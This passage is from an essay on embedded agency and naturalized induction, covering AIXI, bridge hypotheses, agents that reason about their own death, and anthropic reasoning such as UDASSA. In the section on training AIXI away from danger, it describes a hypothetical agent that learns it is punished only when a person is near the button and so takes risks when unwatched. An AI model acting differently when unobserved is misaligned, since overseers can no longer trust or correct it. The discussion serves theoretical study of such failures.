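$$V(\pi_{<t})=\sum_{\pi_t}\rho(\pi_t\mid\pi_{<t})\,\big[\gamma_t\,u(\pi_{1:t})+V(\pi_{1:t})\big]$$

Here $\pi_t$ is the state of the agent's part of the world at time $t$, and $\rho(\pi_t\mid\pi_{<t})$ is the probability that the world will put it in that state, given its earlier states. The utility function $u$ assigns a number between 0 and 1 to the history so far, and $\gamma_t$ is the weight given to time $t$. The best agent is the initial state with the highest value:

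$$\pi^*=\arg\max_{\pi_1\in\Pi^{\tilde l}}V(\pi_1)$$

The set $\Pi^{\tilde l}$ contains all initial programs of at most $\tilde l$ bits, where $\tilde l$ is the maximum length the programmers are prepared to write. After the first step, the agent can grow or shrink as the world allows.

This formula has a single maximum, over the initial program, whereas AIXI's has one for every turn. The world determines everything after that. Orseau and Ring therefore say that the only real choice belongs to whatever process writes the first program, and that the programmers are part of the environment too.

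They illustrate the idea with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a simple rule. The agent is a square of cells, and its utility is 1 as long as a certain pattern inside it, its "heart", survives. Moving patterns called gliders may enter the square and destroy the heart. Suppose one initial program sits still and keeps its heart through each step with probability 0.9, while another dodges and keeps it with probability 0.99. Over the next three steps, weighted equally, the first has a value of $(0.9+0.81+0.729)/3$, or about 0.81, and the second about 0.98. The dodger scores higher under the formula, which doesn't mention sensors or actions, although a square that dodges gliders presumably has something that works like both.

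The formula doesn't require the agent to stay in its original square. Its heart may move across the grid, and Orseau and Ring remark that the boundary between agent and environment may quickly blur or disappear. After the first step, $\pi_t$ is better understood as describing whatever part of the world the utility function depends on, which could be all of it.

Embedding also creates a problem for the theory of optimal agents. If the environment has access to an agent's program, it can give that agent a reward of 0 forever and every other agent a reward of 1. Such an environment exists for every agent, so no reward-seeking agent can match the long-run performance of every other agent in every environment.

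Soares objected that Orseau and Ring's definition does little to explain how an embedded agent should learn, because someone first has to supply $\rho$. In Solomonoff induction, the prior comes from a list of programs and their lengths. Here $\rho$ must already give the probability that the world will turn one state of the agent into another, so whoever supplies it needs beliefs about physics, the agent's surroundings and how matter runs programs. Orseau and Ring suggest a universal prior adjusted to include what people know, but they admit to greatly lacking insight into $\rho$, "the universe in which we live".

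The complaint seems fair, though it is partly about a different problem. The formula defines what makes an initial program good, as judged by someone with beliefs about the world, but leaves open how the program itself should form beliefs. Orseau and Ring use the same strategy for agents that reason about themselves. They rank all possible agents by value instead of saying how such an agent should reason, so the best agent handles self-reference as well as is useful for achieving that value. Benja Fallenstein and Soares, in an abstract published in MIRI's *New paper* (2014), agree that this framework fits the real world better than the traditional one. But they warn that an agent that sees its future versions as ordinary parts of the environment may reason incorrectly and put off an important task forever.

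### Cai's colours

The writer Rob Bensinger approached the problem as one of learning in posts on the discussion site LessWrong in 2013 and 2014. In *Naturalized Induction*, he describes the problem as building an algorithm that makes accurate predictions from data while treating itself, its data and its hypotheses as parts of the physical world.

His example is an imaginary agent called Cai, which sees a sequence of colours (cyan, yellow and magenta) and has to predict the next one:

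CYYM CYYY CYCM CYYY ?

Cai starts by assuming that the world is a closed three-by-three grid of black, white and grey tiles, and that a tile's next state depends on the tiles directly beside, above and below it. It also assumes that it is the black tile in the middle. Only four tiles share an edge with it, and the colours seem to come in groups of four, so Cai guesses that each group represents the tiles to the south, west, north and east, in that order.

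To get from colours to tiles, Cai needs a rule that connects them. Bensinger calls this a bridge rule, and if Cai is uncertain of the rule and can revise it, a bridge hypothesis. According to Hypothesis A, cyan means black, yellow means white and magenta means grey, whichever direction the colour comes from. The data then describe this sequence of tiles:

| Colours | South | West | North | East |
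|---|---|---|---|---|
| CYYM | black | white | white | grey |
| CYYY | black | white | white | white |
| CYCM | black | white | black | grey |
| CYYY | black | white | white | white |

Hypothesis A has a simple bridge between tiles and colours, but its physical laws have to explain why the eastern tile alternates between grey and white and why the northern tile turns black once and then white again. Hypothesis B has a more complicated bridge, which removes most of the complexity from the physical laws. Both hypotheses fit all sixteen colours, but they predict different colours next.

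Cai therefore can't choose a theory of the world by its physics alone. Suppose theory A's physics takes 30 bits to describe and its bridge takes 6, while theory B's physics takes 14 and its bridge takes 20. If each bit halves a theory's weight, as in Solomonoff's prior, A totals 36 bits and B totals 34, so B is four times as probable. If only the physics counted, B would be 65,536 times as probable.

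Without a complexity penalty on bridges, Cai would also favor much worse theories. Bensinger imagines a universe that consists of a single apricot, in which each atom has its own bridge to some complex experience. Its physics is very simple, perhaps 5 bits on the scale above, and its bridge could be made to fit any data. If Cai ignored the bridge's complexity, the apricot theory would be 512 times as probable as B. If the bridge takes 300 bits and Cai counts them, the theory's probability becomes negligible. But the penalty can also be too heavy. An agent that insisted on a very simple bridge would conclude that the world consists of objects shaped like its own sensations, since that would make the bridge trivial.

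It is unclear how heavy the penalty should be. If each bit of the bridge counted double, A would total 42 bits and B 54, making A 4,096 times as probable as B. *Can We Do Without Bridge Hypotheses?* mentions this as one of the risks of drawing a permanent line between physical hypotheses and bridge hypotheses. The choice doesn't arise for a Solomonoff program, because it has only one length. If the program simulates a physical world and then converts part of the simulation into the next symbol, the conversion is in effect a bridge, and its bits count the same as all the others.

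### Bridge axioms and changing hardware

A designer might hope to avoid the question by building in the correct bridge rule as what Bensinger calls a bridge axiom, a rule the agent holds with complete certainty. He objects that designers are never completely certain how an agent's data arise from physical events, and that making the agent certain does not change this. Hardware also changes. Suppose Cai treats Hypothesis A's colour code as an axiom, and a technician swaps the wires for cyan and yellow. Black tiles now look yellow and white ones look cyan, so Cai has to conclude that every black tile it can see turned white and every white one turned black, all at the same moment. If Cai could revise its bridge rule, it could consider the much simpler explanation that something had happened to its eyes.

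An agent like AIXI would cope with the swapped wires, as it would with a faulty camera, because its bridge axiom is only that it receives whatever symbol the environment's program prints. One reader similarly argued that if AIXI looks through a magnifying glass that turns everything upside down, it can learn that the glass inverts the image and that gravity has not reversed. The reader asked how a bridge inside the agent differed from any other filter in the world, such as a pair of spectacles.

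For ordinary sensing, it is hard to find a difference that matters. But Bensinger's bridges are meant to do more than translate sensations into external causes. They can also connect an agent's decisions with the movements that follow, or its experiences with the hardware that produces them. An artificial agent might examine its own circuits under a microscope, see that each transistor has either a positive or a negative voltage, and have to work out which of the two it experiences as a 1. Cai needs this kind of hypothesis too. A single black tile can't carry out Cai's reasoning, so either Cai's computations happen outside the grid or the grid has much finer structure than Cai thinks. According to a comment on *Can We Do Without Bridge Hypotheses?*, a complete bridge for an agent that can die should also specify which physical states correspond to no experience. A filter in front of the agent's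 eyes can't express that, because it assumes the agent is still there to look through it.

### The pill and the volcano

Bensinger's case against the fixed channel rests on influences that do not pass through the senses. A pill could erase an agent's memories or rewrite its program. People can easily imagine such a pill, but an agent like Alice cannot represent it, just as she could not represent Everett's tampering with her tape. A volcano harms a robot by melting it, not by feeding it unhelpful observations, and a robot that drops an anvil on its own head will not observe the result.

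These cases involve two different mistakes. Bensinger uses "Cartesianism" for the belief that one's own computations cannot be located in the physical world, and "immortalism" for the belief that one's experience will never end. He treats immortalism as a symptom of Cartesianism in AIXI, but says that poor self-preservation is neither necessary nor sufficient for being a Cartesian. An agent could think of its mind as separate from all matter and still expect its observations to stop one day. A robot might know exactly which circuits do its thinking and wrongly believe them to be indestructible. The pill is a problem only for Cartesians, since the agent goes on having experiences after taking it, so adding death to AIXI's hypotheses would not solve it.

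An anonymous specialist on AIXI replied, in a comment on *Solomonoff Cartesianism*, that AIXI can represent more changes to itself than Bensinger allows. Suppose that from turn 718 onwards the command to stretch out the left arm moves the right arm. One of the programs that AIXI considers describes a world with exactly this change, and AIXI can learn from its observations that it is in such a world. The same is true of any computable change to its sensors. According to a reader of *The Problem with AIXI* who had discussed the matter with Hutter, Hutter also expects an agent to learn about its body through its percepts, for example by seeing its own hand hold the pen when it writes.

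This is a good reply for arms and cameras, and it covers part of the pill problem. If the pill would make the robot turn left whatever it meant to do, AIXI can consider a world in which every command after the pill produces a left turn, and it can avoid the pill if that world offers less reward. But in this hypothesis AIXI itself is undamaged and goes on issuing sensible commands, which no longer have any effect. When AIXI compares plans, it assumes that at every later step it will choose the best action in light of a complete record of the past. That assumption is false if the pill damages the record or the part of the machine that chooses. AIXI can't learn this from its observations, because the assumption is part of its formula and not one of its hypotheses. The report of Hutter's view allows for the same gap, saying that the agent will model its hardware, except perhaps for the part that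 produces and stores its actions.

### The anvil and the end of experience

Hutter had represented a robot's death as an endless run of zero reward. The anonymous specialist defended that choice, seeing no real difference between receiving no more observations and receiving "nothing" forever along with the worst possible reward. Bensinger answers in *The Problem with AIXI* that AIXI would never strongly expect such a future, just as an inductor that has seen only 0s and 1s will not expect a 2, because for any program that prints the data so far and then prints "death" forever, a simpler one continues in some other way.

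His argument is weaker if death looks like something familiar to the agent than if it is a symbol the agent has never received. A robot whose camera has gone black in several power cuts has already seen what a dead camera looks like, and "black from now on" is a short description of what could come next. The robot might then expect an anvil to black out the camera too. It would still falsely believe that it would be there to see the blackness, but that might do no harm.

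Other readers of *Solomonoff Cartesianism* doubted that the anvil had much to do with Cartesianism. One pointed out that any agent that learns by trial and error is in danger where mistakes are irreversible, whether or not it can represent itself. People avoid cutting off their fingers without having tried it, which this reader attributed to innate knowledge. Bensinger replied that people also learn from the deaths of others. They see that anvils kill creatures like themselves and conclude that an anvil would kill them too. AIXI can't draw this conclusion in the same way, because no computable program can simulate AIXI, so its hypotheses never contain an agent like itself. Another reader thought this underestimates AIXI. If a person can work out that observations will end when an anvil lands, AIXI should find the same explanation, since the shortest programs that still fit its observations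 after a long education will probably be the ones that describe the world correctly.

Training is a more practical remedy. In the dialogue *The Problem with AIXI*, an imaginary defender of AIXI named Xia suggests lowering its reward a little whenever it lifts an anvil over its head or plays near a volcano, so that it learns to fear danger without understanding death. Bensinger gives several reasons why this might fail. Some dangers give no warning until it is too late. An agent that has received only small, temporary punishments for approaching a cliff might suppose that there is a large reward at the bottom and jump. It might also notice that it is punished only when a person has a hand near the button, and go to the cliff when nobody is there. He concedes that Solomonoff inductors generalize extremely well and that, after training on eight deadly things, they would probably recognize a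 ninth.

Bensinger argues that the more direct solution of letting AIXI consider programs that halt would not help either. Removing the halt instruction from any halting program that fits the data so far gives a shorter program that fits the same data, because the original never reached that instruction. If the instruction and the condition for reaching it take up 10 bits, the shorter program starts out 1,024 times as probable, and none of the agent's observations so far can be evidence for the original over the shorter one.

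Another reader of *The Problem with AIXI* noted, however, that AIXI already considers histories that end, because a program can run forever without printing another symbol. For example, a program might simulate a robot's surroundings and print whatever bits appear on a certain simulated wire. If an anvil crushed the wire, the program might search for it forever. Keeping the observations coming would then take extra instructions, so the program in which they end would be simpler.

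Programs that fall silent are the reason why Solomonoff's probabilities for the next symbol can add up to less than 1, which Hutter had treated as a blemish. Jarryd Martin, Tom Everitt and Hutter gave the missing part a meaning in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016). They interpret it as the agent's own estimate of the probability that it is about to die. If $h$ is the history and $a$ the next action, this is

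$$P(\text{death}\mid h,a)=1-\sum_{e}\xi(e\mid h,a)$$

where the sum runs over all the perceptions $e$ that might come next. If the possible perceptions have a total probability of 0.97 after one action and 0.60 after another, the agent gives itself a 3% chance of dying if it takes the first and a 40% chance if it takes the second. Mathematically, this is the same as adding a state of death that the agent can never leave and in which its reward is always 0.

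Whether such an agent tries to stay alive depends on an arbitrary feature of its rewards, namely whether they are positive or negative. Suppose it expects a reward of 0.5 in each of the next ten turns, for a total of 5, and that a risky action would bring a 20% chance of immediate death and otherwise the same rewards. The risky action is then worth 4, so the agent avoids it. Subtracting 1 from every reward would normally make no difference, because the total would fall by the same amount for every action. But the subtraction doesn't apply to turns the agent misses by dying. The safe action is now worth −5 and the risky one −4, so the agent prefers the risk. Martin, Everitt and Hutter describe this as a change from dogmatic self-preservation to suicide.

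Their result refutes the claim that AIXI cannot represent the end of its experience, but it does not show that AIXI will expect to die when it should. Each turn that the agent survives eliminates the programs that would have stopped producing output by then, and Martin, Everitt and Hutter prove that the agent's confidence in its survival grows over time. A machine that wears out should grow less confident. The result also does not address the pill, because a program that stops producing output represents the end of the agent's data, not damage to a mind that continues to receive data.

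### Flint's objection

Alex Flint, another reader of Bensinger's posts, thought that bridge hypotheses might bring back the boundary they were supposed to remove, because they have to connect something inside the agent with the world outside. Flint imagined an AI built out of gears and pulleys and asked where its internal information processing stopped and the rest of the world began. An engineer could draw a line around certain gears because it was useful to think of them as carrying out a calculation. But the line would only be part of the engineer's description, since nothing physical would set those gears apart from the others.

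Bensinger answers in *Can We Do Without Bridge Hypotheses?* that data and hypotheses differ in function but need not differ in what they are made of. To learn, an agent needs both beliefs and something that changes them. Cai would never form expectations if it had only its colour data, and could never improve its hypotheses if it had only those. If it had both but no bridge between them, it would collect data without using them. Bensinger compares the distinction to that between a leg and the ground, which are both physical, and notes that the unity of the Earth does not make one leg best for walking on it. An agent could likewise believe that its data and hypotheses were patterns in the same circuits, and still distinguish them in its reasoning because they had different functions.

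This answers the charge of dualism. But Flint had also asked where the line is, and we can't tell which gears do which job just from knowing that the jobs differ. In Cai's case, Bensinger stipulated that the colours were the data. In a real machine, someone has to decide which physical events will change its beliefs. If the designer decides this permanently, the agent again has a fixed channel, though it may now have true beliefs about what the channel is made of. A participant in the discussion of *Solomonoff Cartesianism* suggested letting the agent decide. It could treat arbitrary events in its own working memory as observations and condition on them.

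## How an agent updates when its evidence is an event in its own memory

In his 2013 posts on naturalized induction, Rob Bensinger defined an agent's data broadly enough to include events inside its own hardware. When light strikes a person's retina, nerve cells fire and the visual cortex assembles a picture, which the brain uses to judge what kind of world it is in. Bensinger treats this picture as the datum. He also counts other internal facts as data, such as a machine's sense of how much working memory it is using. If an AI senses 8 gigabytes in use, it can rule out every world in which no copy of it has at least that much memory.

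An agent could treat all its evidence this way. It would then condition on memory events. A memory event is the physical occurrence of a particular record in the agent's memory, so the evidence always has the form "this record exists in my memory". A bridge hypothesis, which links the agent's data to physical states of the world, describes how the record could have come about. For a possible world $w$, a bridge $b$ and a record $r$, the rule is

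$$P(w,b\mid r)\;\propto\;P(w,b)\times P(r\mid w,b)$$

The sign $\propto$ means "proportional to", because the formula leaves out the division by $P(r)$.

The agent updates by ordinary conditionalization, but on an unusual kind of evidence: a physical event in its own memory, such as a pattern of charge in certain cells. Because the event is physical, the agent can consider heat, intruders and faulty wiring as possible causes. Schwarz's robot also became certain of something when a signal arrived, but that was a tag with no physical content.

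The agent still gives the record a probability of 1, even if a fault causes its memory to be misread. Suppose the read-out circuit turns a stored 0 into a 1. The agent then calculates with a 1, so the event it conditions on is the arrival of a 1 at the processor, and the stored 0 becomes another hidden cause to reason about. In this sense the agent can't be wrong about which record it is using, but it can still be wrong about the outside world or about what the same memory contained an hour ago.

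Few authors state the proposal explicitly. Demski's *Understanding Trust* builds something close to it into the definitions of a theory of self-modifying agents. It defines a policy as a function from observations to actions, and it counts any state that persists inside the agent, including memory, as part of the observation. Past events can then affect the agent's choice only through what they have left in its memory, and editing that memory amounts to showing the agent something different.

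The agent does need to track which of its memories are evidence. In *Can We Do Without Bridge Hypotheses?* Bensinger considers merging perceptions and expectations into a single process and says he doesn't know what this would look like. He also warns that an agent whose picture of itself blurs the two will make systematic errors. For instance, a robot that stored the prediction "the lamp will be green" and later mistook it for an observation would wrongly treat its guess as confirmed.

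### A lamp and a log

In this example, which uses invented numbers, a lamp is green or red with equal probability, and a robot finds the record "green" in its memory. The robot gives a 90% probability to the hypothesis that these records come from a sound camera, which always gets the colour right, and 10% to the hypothesis that something writes "green" regardless of the lamp. Later the robot finds another record, an entry in a log of outside tampering. Such an entry has a 5% probability if the camera is sound and an 80% probability if something is overwriting the records.

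| Lamp and source of the record | Before | Likelihood of "green" | After "green" | Likelihood of the log entry | After both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green, sound camera | 45% | 1 | 82% | .05 | 22% |
| Red, sound camera | 45% | 0 | 0% | .05 | 0% |
| Green, overwriting | 5% | 1 | 9% | .8 | 39% |
| Red, overwriting | 5% | 1 | 9% | .8 | 39% |

After the first record, the probability that the lamp is green is $.50/.55$, or 91%, not 100%, because overwriting would have produced the same record even if the lamp were red. After the log entry, the probability drops to $.0625/.1025$, or 61%. The robot is still as certain that its memory contains the word "green", but overwriting is now a more likely explanation for how the word got there.

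A Solomonoff predictor can also allow for a faulty camera, so it could match the robot's reasoning up to this point. Unlike the robot, it can't account for interference with data it has already received. Suppose the camera wrote "red" yesterday and an intruder changed the record to "green" overnight. When "red" arrived, the predictor deleted every program that printed "green", and none of the remaining programs describes a change to the predictor's own stored data. The robot can form a single hypothesis that the camera wrote "red", the intruder altered the record, and the memory therefore contains "green" today.

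How well this works depends on what the intruder can reach. An empty log would have raised the probability of green from 91% to 98%, because overwriting usually leaves an entry. But if intruders always clean the log, an empty log is slightly more likely under overwriting than with a working camera, and the probability stays at about 91%. In the extreme case, the robot might consider the hypothesis that someone fabricated its entire memory a moment ago. If a forger would have produced exactly these records, the robot can't use them to refute that hypothesis and must rely on having given it a low prior probability.

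### Two roads to Shangri-La

The robot reaches the same answer whether it updates after each record or conditions on both at once, as long as its memory loses nothing. If a fault erases the word "green" after the robot has seen both records, a robot that updates step by step stays at 61%. A robot that conditions afresh on what is left in its memory has only the log entry, which favours neither colour, so it goes back to 50%.

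Frank Arntzenius gives a sharper case in *Some Problems for Conditionalization and Reflection* (2003). A traveller is going to Shangri-La, and its guardians toss a fair coin to choose her route. If it lands heads, she goes through the mountains and keeps her memories of the trip. If it lands tails, she goes by sea, and when she arrives the guardians replace her memories of the sea with false memories of the mountains. She knows all this in advance. The coin lands heads, so she sees the mountains on the way and is certain of heads. But after she arrives, she would remember mountains however the coin had landed. Arntzenius concludes that her probability for heads should then fall to 1/2, even though nobody has altered her memory.

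An agent that conditions on memory events reaches this answer by Bayes' rule. Before the toss, each outcome had a probability of 1/2, and a memory of mountains on arrival has a likelihood of 1 under both, so the probability of heads remains 1/2. The method also works if the guardians are less reliable. Suppose a device at the end of each road swaps her memories for those of the other road, with a probability of 10% in the mountains and 40% by the sea. A memory of mountains then has a likelihood of 90% under heads and 40% under tails, so the probability of heads is 69%.

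A traveller who conditionalizes step by step would keep her probability of heads at 1, because no new evidence can lower a probability of 1. In this case she would also be right. The same rule requires a traveller who came by the sea to stay at 0, even though she remembers only mountains. If the guardians replace her probabilities along with her memories, she arrives wrongly certain of heads. From the inside, her state is then the same as that of the traveller who is rightly certain. An agent can therefore follow the step-by-step rule only if nothing interferes with its stored probabilities, and an agent in the world has no guarantee of that.

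The fall from 1 to 1/2 conflicts with the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's Reflection principle. Reflection is close to the requirement Demski kept, that an agent should not be able to predict which way its own opinion will move. It makes an exception for mishaps such as a blow to the head. On the mountain road, the traveller knows that her probability will soon be 1/2, but she would be foolish to adopt that probability while she can see the mountains. Rescorla (2016) recounts in *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books* that van Fraassen defended Reflection with the same kind of betting argument that others use to defend conditionalization. Some philosophers find Reflection so implausible that they conclude that this kind of argument is flawed.

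On the mountain road, a bookmaker charges the traveller a dollar for a ticket that pays a dollar if the coin landed heads. After she arrives, he buys it back for 50 cents, which she now considers fair, so she loses 50 cents. On the sea road he would do the same with a ticket on tails. But the bookmaker has to know which road she took when she no longer does. If she knew his plan, she could infer from his offer to buy back a ticket on heads that she had come through the mountains, and she would refuse. Briggs argues that what matters about a set of losing bets is whether it reveals incoherence in the agent's opinions, not whether the bets take place at different times. By that test, the bets don't seem to count against the traveller, because her opinions fit together at every moment. She loses money because she has good reason to distrust her memory.

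The traveller may still be conditionalizing. The discussion *person moments make sense of anthropics* claims that none of Arntzenius's five puzzles requires any other way of updating beliefs, provided the agent has hypotheses about which moment of a person's life this is. Only two possible moments of arrival fit the traveller's memories, one after heads and one after tails, and they had equal prior probabilities.

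Persi Diaconis and Sandy Zabell asked when a change of opinion, whatever its cause, could count as conditionalization in some larger space of possibilities. *Superconditioning* (2024) extends their account to a shift from one prior to a set of possible posteriors. It proves that such a shift counts as conditionalization exactly when it satisfies a generalized form of Reflection, which requires the prior to be a weighted average of the posteriors. On the mountain road the traveller's probability is 1, but she then loses what she learned there, and her only possible probability on arrival is 1/2. No weighted average of the posteriors can equal 1, so adding further propositions can't turn her arrival into a case of learning. The shift from her opinion before the toss to her opinion on arrival does meet the requirement, since both are 1/2.

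### Judging by present evidence alone

To condition afresh on present memory is to follow what philosophers call ur-prior conditionalization:

$$P_t(A)=P_{\text{ur}}(A\mid E_t)$$

Here $E_t$ is all the evidence the agent has at time $t$, and $P_{\text{ur}}$, the ur-prior, is a set of probabilities that never changes. Yesterday's probabilities don't appear in the formula. For an agent that conditions on memory events, $E_t$ is everything now in its memory, or at least in the part it treats as evidence.

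The philosophers Christopher Meacham (2010) and Brian Hedden (2015) defended rules of this kind. According to Hedden's time-slice rationality, what you ought to believe now doesn't depend directly on what you believed earlier. Your beliefs about your own past opinions count in the same way as your beliefs about other people's. One reason for this view is that it can be unclear whether a past person and a present one are the same. If an engineer copies a robot's memory into two new bodies and scraps the old one, a step-by-step rule has to specify which of the new robots, if either, must start from the old robot's probabilities. Under Hedden's rule, each new robot uses the records it has.

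The rule would have helped Alice, whose environment, Everett, rewrote the four probabilities on her tape. If she had recomputed them every turn from the original 25% each and her record of the exchange, she would have recovered 50% for "always 1" and 50% for "copy". Everett could still mislead her by altering the record, but she could allow for that as the robot did with the lamp. She would have no defence if he altered the original probabilities or the circuit that does the arithmetic. Judging by present evidence gives an intruder fewer things to tamper with, but some part of the machine still has to work properly without the agent checking it.

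No real machine can keep every record, but a robot that deletes its video of the lamp and keeps the note "91% green" can treat the note as a new memory event. Hedden replaces Reflection with a norm of deferring to agents you consider experts, and a robot's past self may be one of them. How much weight the robot should give the note then depends on how competent it thinks it was when it wrote the note, and on whether anyone could have changed the note since.

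A harder objection concerns the ur-prior. Suppose the robot with the lamp could reasonably assign a prior probability of either 10% or 50% to overwriting. Given the record "green", it would be 91% confident in green with the first prior and 67% with the second. If it switched between the two priors every hour, its opinion would be reasonable at every moment. But it would also repeatedly buy a one-dollar ticket on green for 91 cents and sell it an hour later for 67 cents, without ever receiving new evidence. Hedden can condemn the switching because he holds that a given body of evidence permits exactly one set of opinions, but that is a strong claim, and without it the rule allows the robot to switch.

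Michael Titelbaum argues that changing one's beliefs while the evidence stays the same is wrong because it undermines reasoning, which takes time. This seems especially convincing for machines. To work out the 61% in the lamp example, the robot has to multiply four priors by their likelihoods, add up the results and divide. If the priors change halfway through, the answer follows from neither the old priors nor the new ones. So even an agent that judges only by its present evidence relies on its own past for short periods.

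Titelbaum's own rule keeps a link between times and still lets an agent lose certainties. If $C_1$ and $C_2$ stand for what the agent is certain of at two times, then

$$P_1(A\mid C_2\text{ without }C_1)=P_2(A\mid C_1\text{ without }C_2)$$

Under the rule, the agent's opinions at the two times must agree once it supposes, at each time, whatever it is certain of only at the other. The traveller was certain of heads on the road, so after she arrives, her probability for heads on the supposition that she really came through the mountains should still be 1. Her overall probability for heads can still be 1/2, which the rule gives when it compares her arrival with the time before the toss. This is a good standard for an onlooker who knows the agent's whole history, but it is harder for the agent itself to use because it has to work out its earlier probabilities from its present memory.

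### Which record is mine

In all these cases, the evidence was that a record exists in *my* memory, and a complete physical description of the world may not determine which memory is mine. Suppose worlds A and B are equally likely at first. World A contains one machine with a certain memory, and world B contains two machines with exactly that memory. A machine with this memory has to infer which world it is in.

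The agent might take its evidence to be that some machine has this memory. That is true in both worlds, so the likelihood is 1 in each and the probability of A stays at 1/2. This reading fails in large worlds. If a million robots of the same design each face their own lamp, at least one of them almost certainly has the record "green", whatever the colour of any particular lamp. A robot that conditions only on the record existing somewhere therefore learns almost nothing about its own lamp.

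Another rule, which philosophers call the self-indication assumption, multiplies the probability of each world by the number of matching machines in it. The weights are $\tfrac12\times1$ for A and $\tfrac12\times2$ for B, so A gets probability 1/3. This rule handles the robots and their lamps well, but it gives much more weight to worlds with many matching machines. If B contained a trillion of them, the machine would be almost certain of B before looking at anything else. If B contained infinitely many, there would be no sensible way to divide the probability among them.

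Under Nick Bostrom's self-sampling assumption, the machine reasons as if it were drawn at random from a reference class of observers. If the class contains only matching machines, the draw is certain to match in either world, and the probability of A is 1/2. If each world contains ten machines and all ten belong to the class, the chance of drawing a match is 1/10 in A and 2/10 in B, and the probability of A is 1/3. The answer depends on which class is used, and physics provides no basis for choosing one.

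The copies may also be the same agent at different times. In the Sleeping Beauty problem, experimenters toss a fair coin and wake Beauty once if it lands heads. If it lands tails, they wake her twice and erase her memory of the first waking before the second. Her memory is the same at each of the three possible wakings, and philosophers disagree about whether she should assign heads a probability of 1/2 or 1/3. In a reply to a comment on *Can We Do Without Bridge Hypotheses?*, Bensinger acknowledged that knowledge of who and where one is did not seem to be a solved problem.

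### Paying for the address

One proposal, UDASSA (the universal distribution plus the absolute self-selection assumption), applies Solomonoff's prior to the question. Wei Dai introduced it on an internet mailing list in the late 1990s, and Finney (2005) stated it compactly in *UD + ASSA*.

*UDASSA* applies the universal distribution, which is Solomonoff's prior, to strings that encode observer-moments. An observer-moment is a stretch of an observer's experience too short to contain any perceptible change. *UDASSA* explains that one could encode an observer-moment by scanning a brain at a given instant and writing the result in a standard format. For a machine, the string might be the content of its memory. Under the absolute self-selection assumption, you regard your present observer-moment as a random draw from all observer-moments, weighted by the universal distribution. Solomonoff's predictor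 weighs the programs that print its whole history of inputs, whereas an agent that used UDASSA would weigh the programs that print its present memory, so it would not need to assume that its earlier inputs had survived intact.

According to *Summary of UDASSA*, most of the weight of observers like us probably comes from programs with two parts. One part creates a universe in which observers evolve, and the other selects an observer and prints its state. The selecting part is a locator, in effect the observer's address. If the universe takes $u$ bits to describe and the locator $a$ bits, the program contributes a weight of

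$$2^{-(u+a)}$$

Suppose worlds A and B each take 100 bits to describe, and locating a copy of the agent in either takes another 20. A has one copy, so it contributes a weight of $2^{-120}$. B has two copies and contributes that much for each, so A gets a probability of 1/3. But if the shortest way to locate a copy in B is to find the pair in 20 bits and use one more bit to pick out one of the two, each copy contributes $2^{-121}$. B's total is then $2^{-120}$, and A gets a probability of 1/2. *UDASSA* finds the same ambiguity in Sleeping Beauty and leaves it unresolved. The ambiguity also explains why readers disagree about whether duplicates matter. *Summary of UDASSA* assumes that even exact copies add weight, while a comment on *“UDT2” and “against UD+ASSA”* doubts that they must.

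UDASSA handles infinities better. If world B contains infinitely many copies with locators of 20 bits, 21 bits, 22 bits and so on, its total weight is $2^{-120}(1+\tfrac12+\tfrac14+\cdots)$, which is only twice the weight of A. UDASSA also limits what can count as a record. A complicated enough code could read any memory into the random motion of atoms in a brick wall, but the locator would have to include the code, whose length would make the contribution negligible, much as a penalty on complex bridges ruled out Bensinger's apricot. *UDASSA* considers a mind running in encrypted form while the only key is in another galaxy. A program could still extract the mind by first finding the key, but it would need extra bits to specify where the key is.

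A drawback of this view is that some observers become more probable than others for reasons that seem irrelevant. If one machine has a 20-bit locator and its exact duplicate has a 30-bit locator, each should assign odds of 1,024 to 1 to being the one with the 20-bit locator. The machine with the 30-bit locator will therefore be confidently wrong, although it is just as real. *UDASSA* notes that a person could gain weight by standing closer to some natural landmark. In the discussion *What are the consequences of UD+ASSA?* (2007), Dai accepted that an agent might on this view prefer to have a unique, easily found arrow pointing at it. He did not think the example was devastating, since building the arrow might not be worthwhile.

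By then Dai had given up the theory. One of his reasons, in *against UD+ASSA, part 2* (2007), is that there are infinitely many universal machines and no obvious reason to choose one over another. For Solomonoff's predictor, enough data will outweigh the choice, because changing the machine adds at most a constant to the length of each program. Data can't do this for locators. Two exact duplicates have the same data, so nothing in their memories can correct an arbitrary choice of machine that favours one address over the other.

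Dai also objected that the universal distribution allows only computable worlds. Finney (2005) had already noted in *Problems with the Universal Distribution* that it assigns zero probability to a device that could determine, for any program, whether it will ever halt. One should therefore adopt the distribution only if one is certain that no such device can exist. Dai worried that an AI built on UDASSA could never come to believe in such a device, whatever evidence it saw.

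Dai (2007), in *against UD+ASSA, part 1*, questioned whether an agent needs the probability of being a particular copy. In his example, a mad scientist has uploaded you to a computer and throws a fair ten-sided die. If it lands on 0, he makes 90 duplicates of you. Every copy then has to guess whether it landed on 0, and he will support your family if the guess is right. With one universe for each side of the die, there are 91 copies where it landed on 0 and 9 elsewhere, so UDASSA gives you a 91% probability of being where it landed on 0. But Dai would answer "no", because that answer helps his family in nine of the ten universes. Finney replied that most people would answer the same way even if the copies had diverged for days, when they would find it compelling to think they were in the larger group. He concluded that the choice doesn't test the probability. Dai answered that if the right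 choice doesn't depend on the probability, there is little reason to compute it.

Another participant, Stathis Papaioannou, pointed out that the scientist duplicates the player but not the family. If each copy could win a reward only for itself, the number of copies would matter again. Dai's case still shows that an agent can sometimes choose well without knowing which copy it is, but it is less helpful for a robot that has to work out the colour of the lamp in front of it.

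### Whether a locator is a boundary

A locator picks out the part of a simulated world that counts as the agent's data, so it draws the kind of boundary that Alex Flint could not find among the gears and pulleys of his imagined AI. But this boundary is part of a hypothesis, so an agent can consider many locators at once and give more weight to those that account for its records in fewer bits. A locator can also be a procedure that keeps track of a machine through repairs and rewiring, which a fixed set of input wires can't do.

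The change matters most for the assumption that the world influences the agent only through its inputs. In a two-part program, the locator points to a memory inside the simulated universe, where intruders, pills and volcanoes can alter it. A program in which an intruder changed "red" to "green" prints "green" and gets its share of the weight. The agent still takes its current string as certain, but it can doubt everything the string implies about the past.

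The fixed format remains almost unchanged. An observer-moment has to be a finite string, and somebody has to choose the standard for writing it. If the standard leaves out the processor's temperature, for example, the temperature can't be evidence unless something else in the string depends on it. The lamp example depends on a similar choice, since the robot looked for its records in certain cells and ignored the rest of its body.

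Uncertainty about locators cannot settle which string the agent uses either. To apply UDASSA, or any workable approximation to it, a real machine has to feed some definite record into the calculation, and its wiring determines which one. The agent may revise all its hypotheses about where in the universe that record is, while the same wiring still determines what evidence it uses to revise them.

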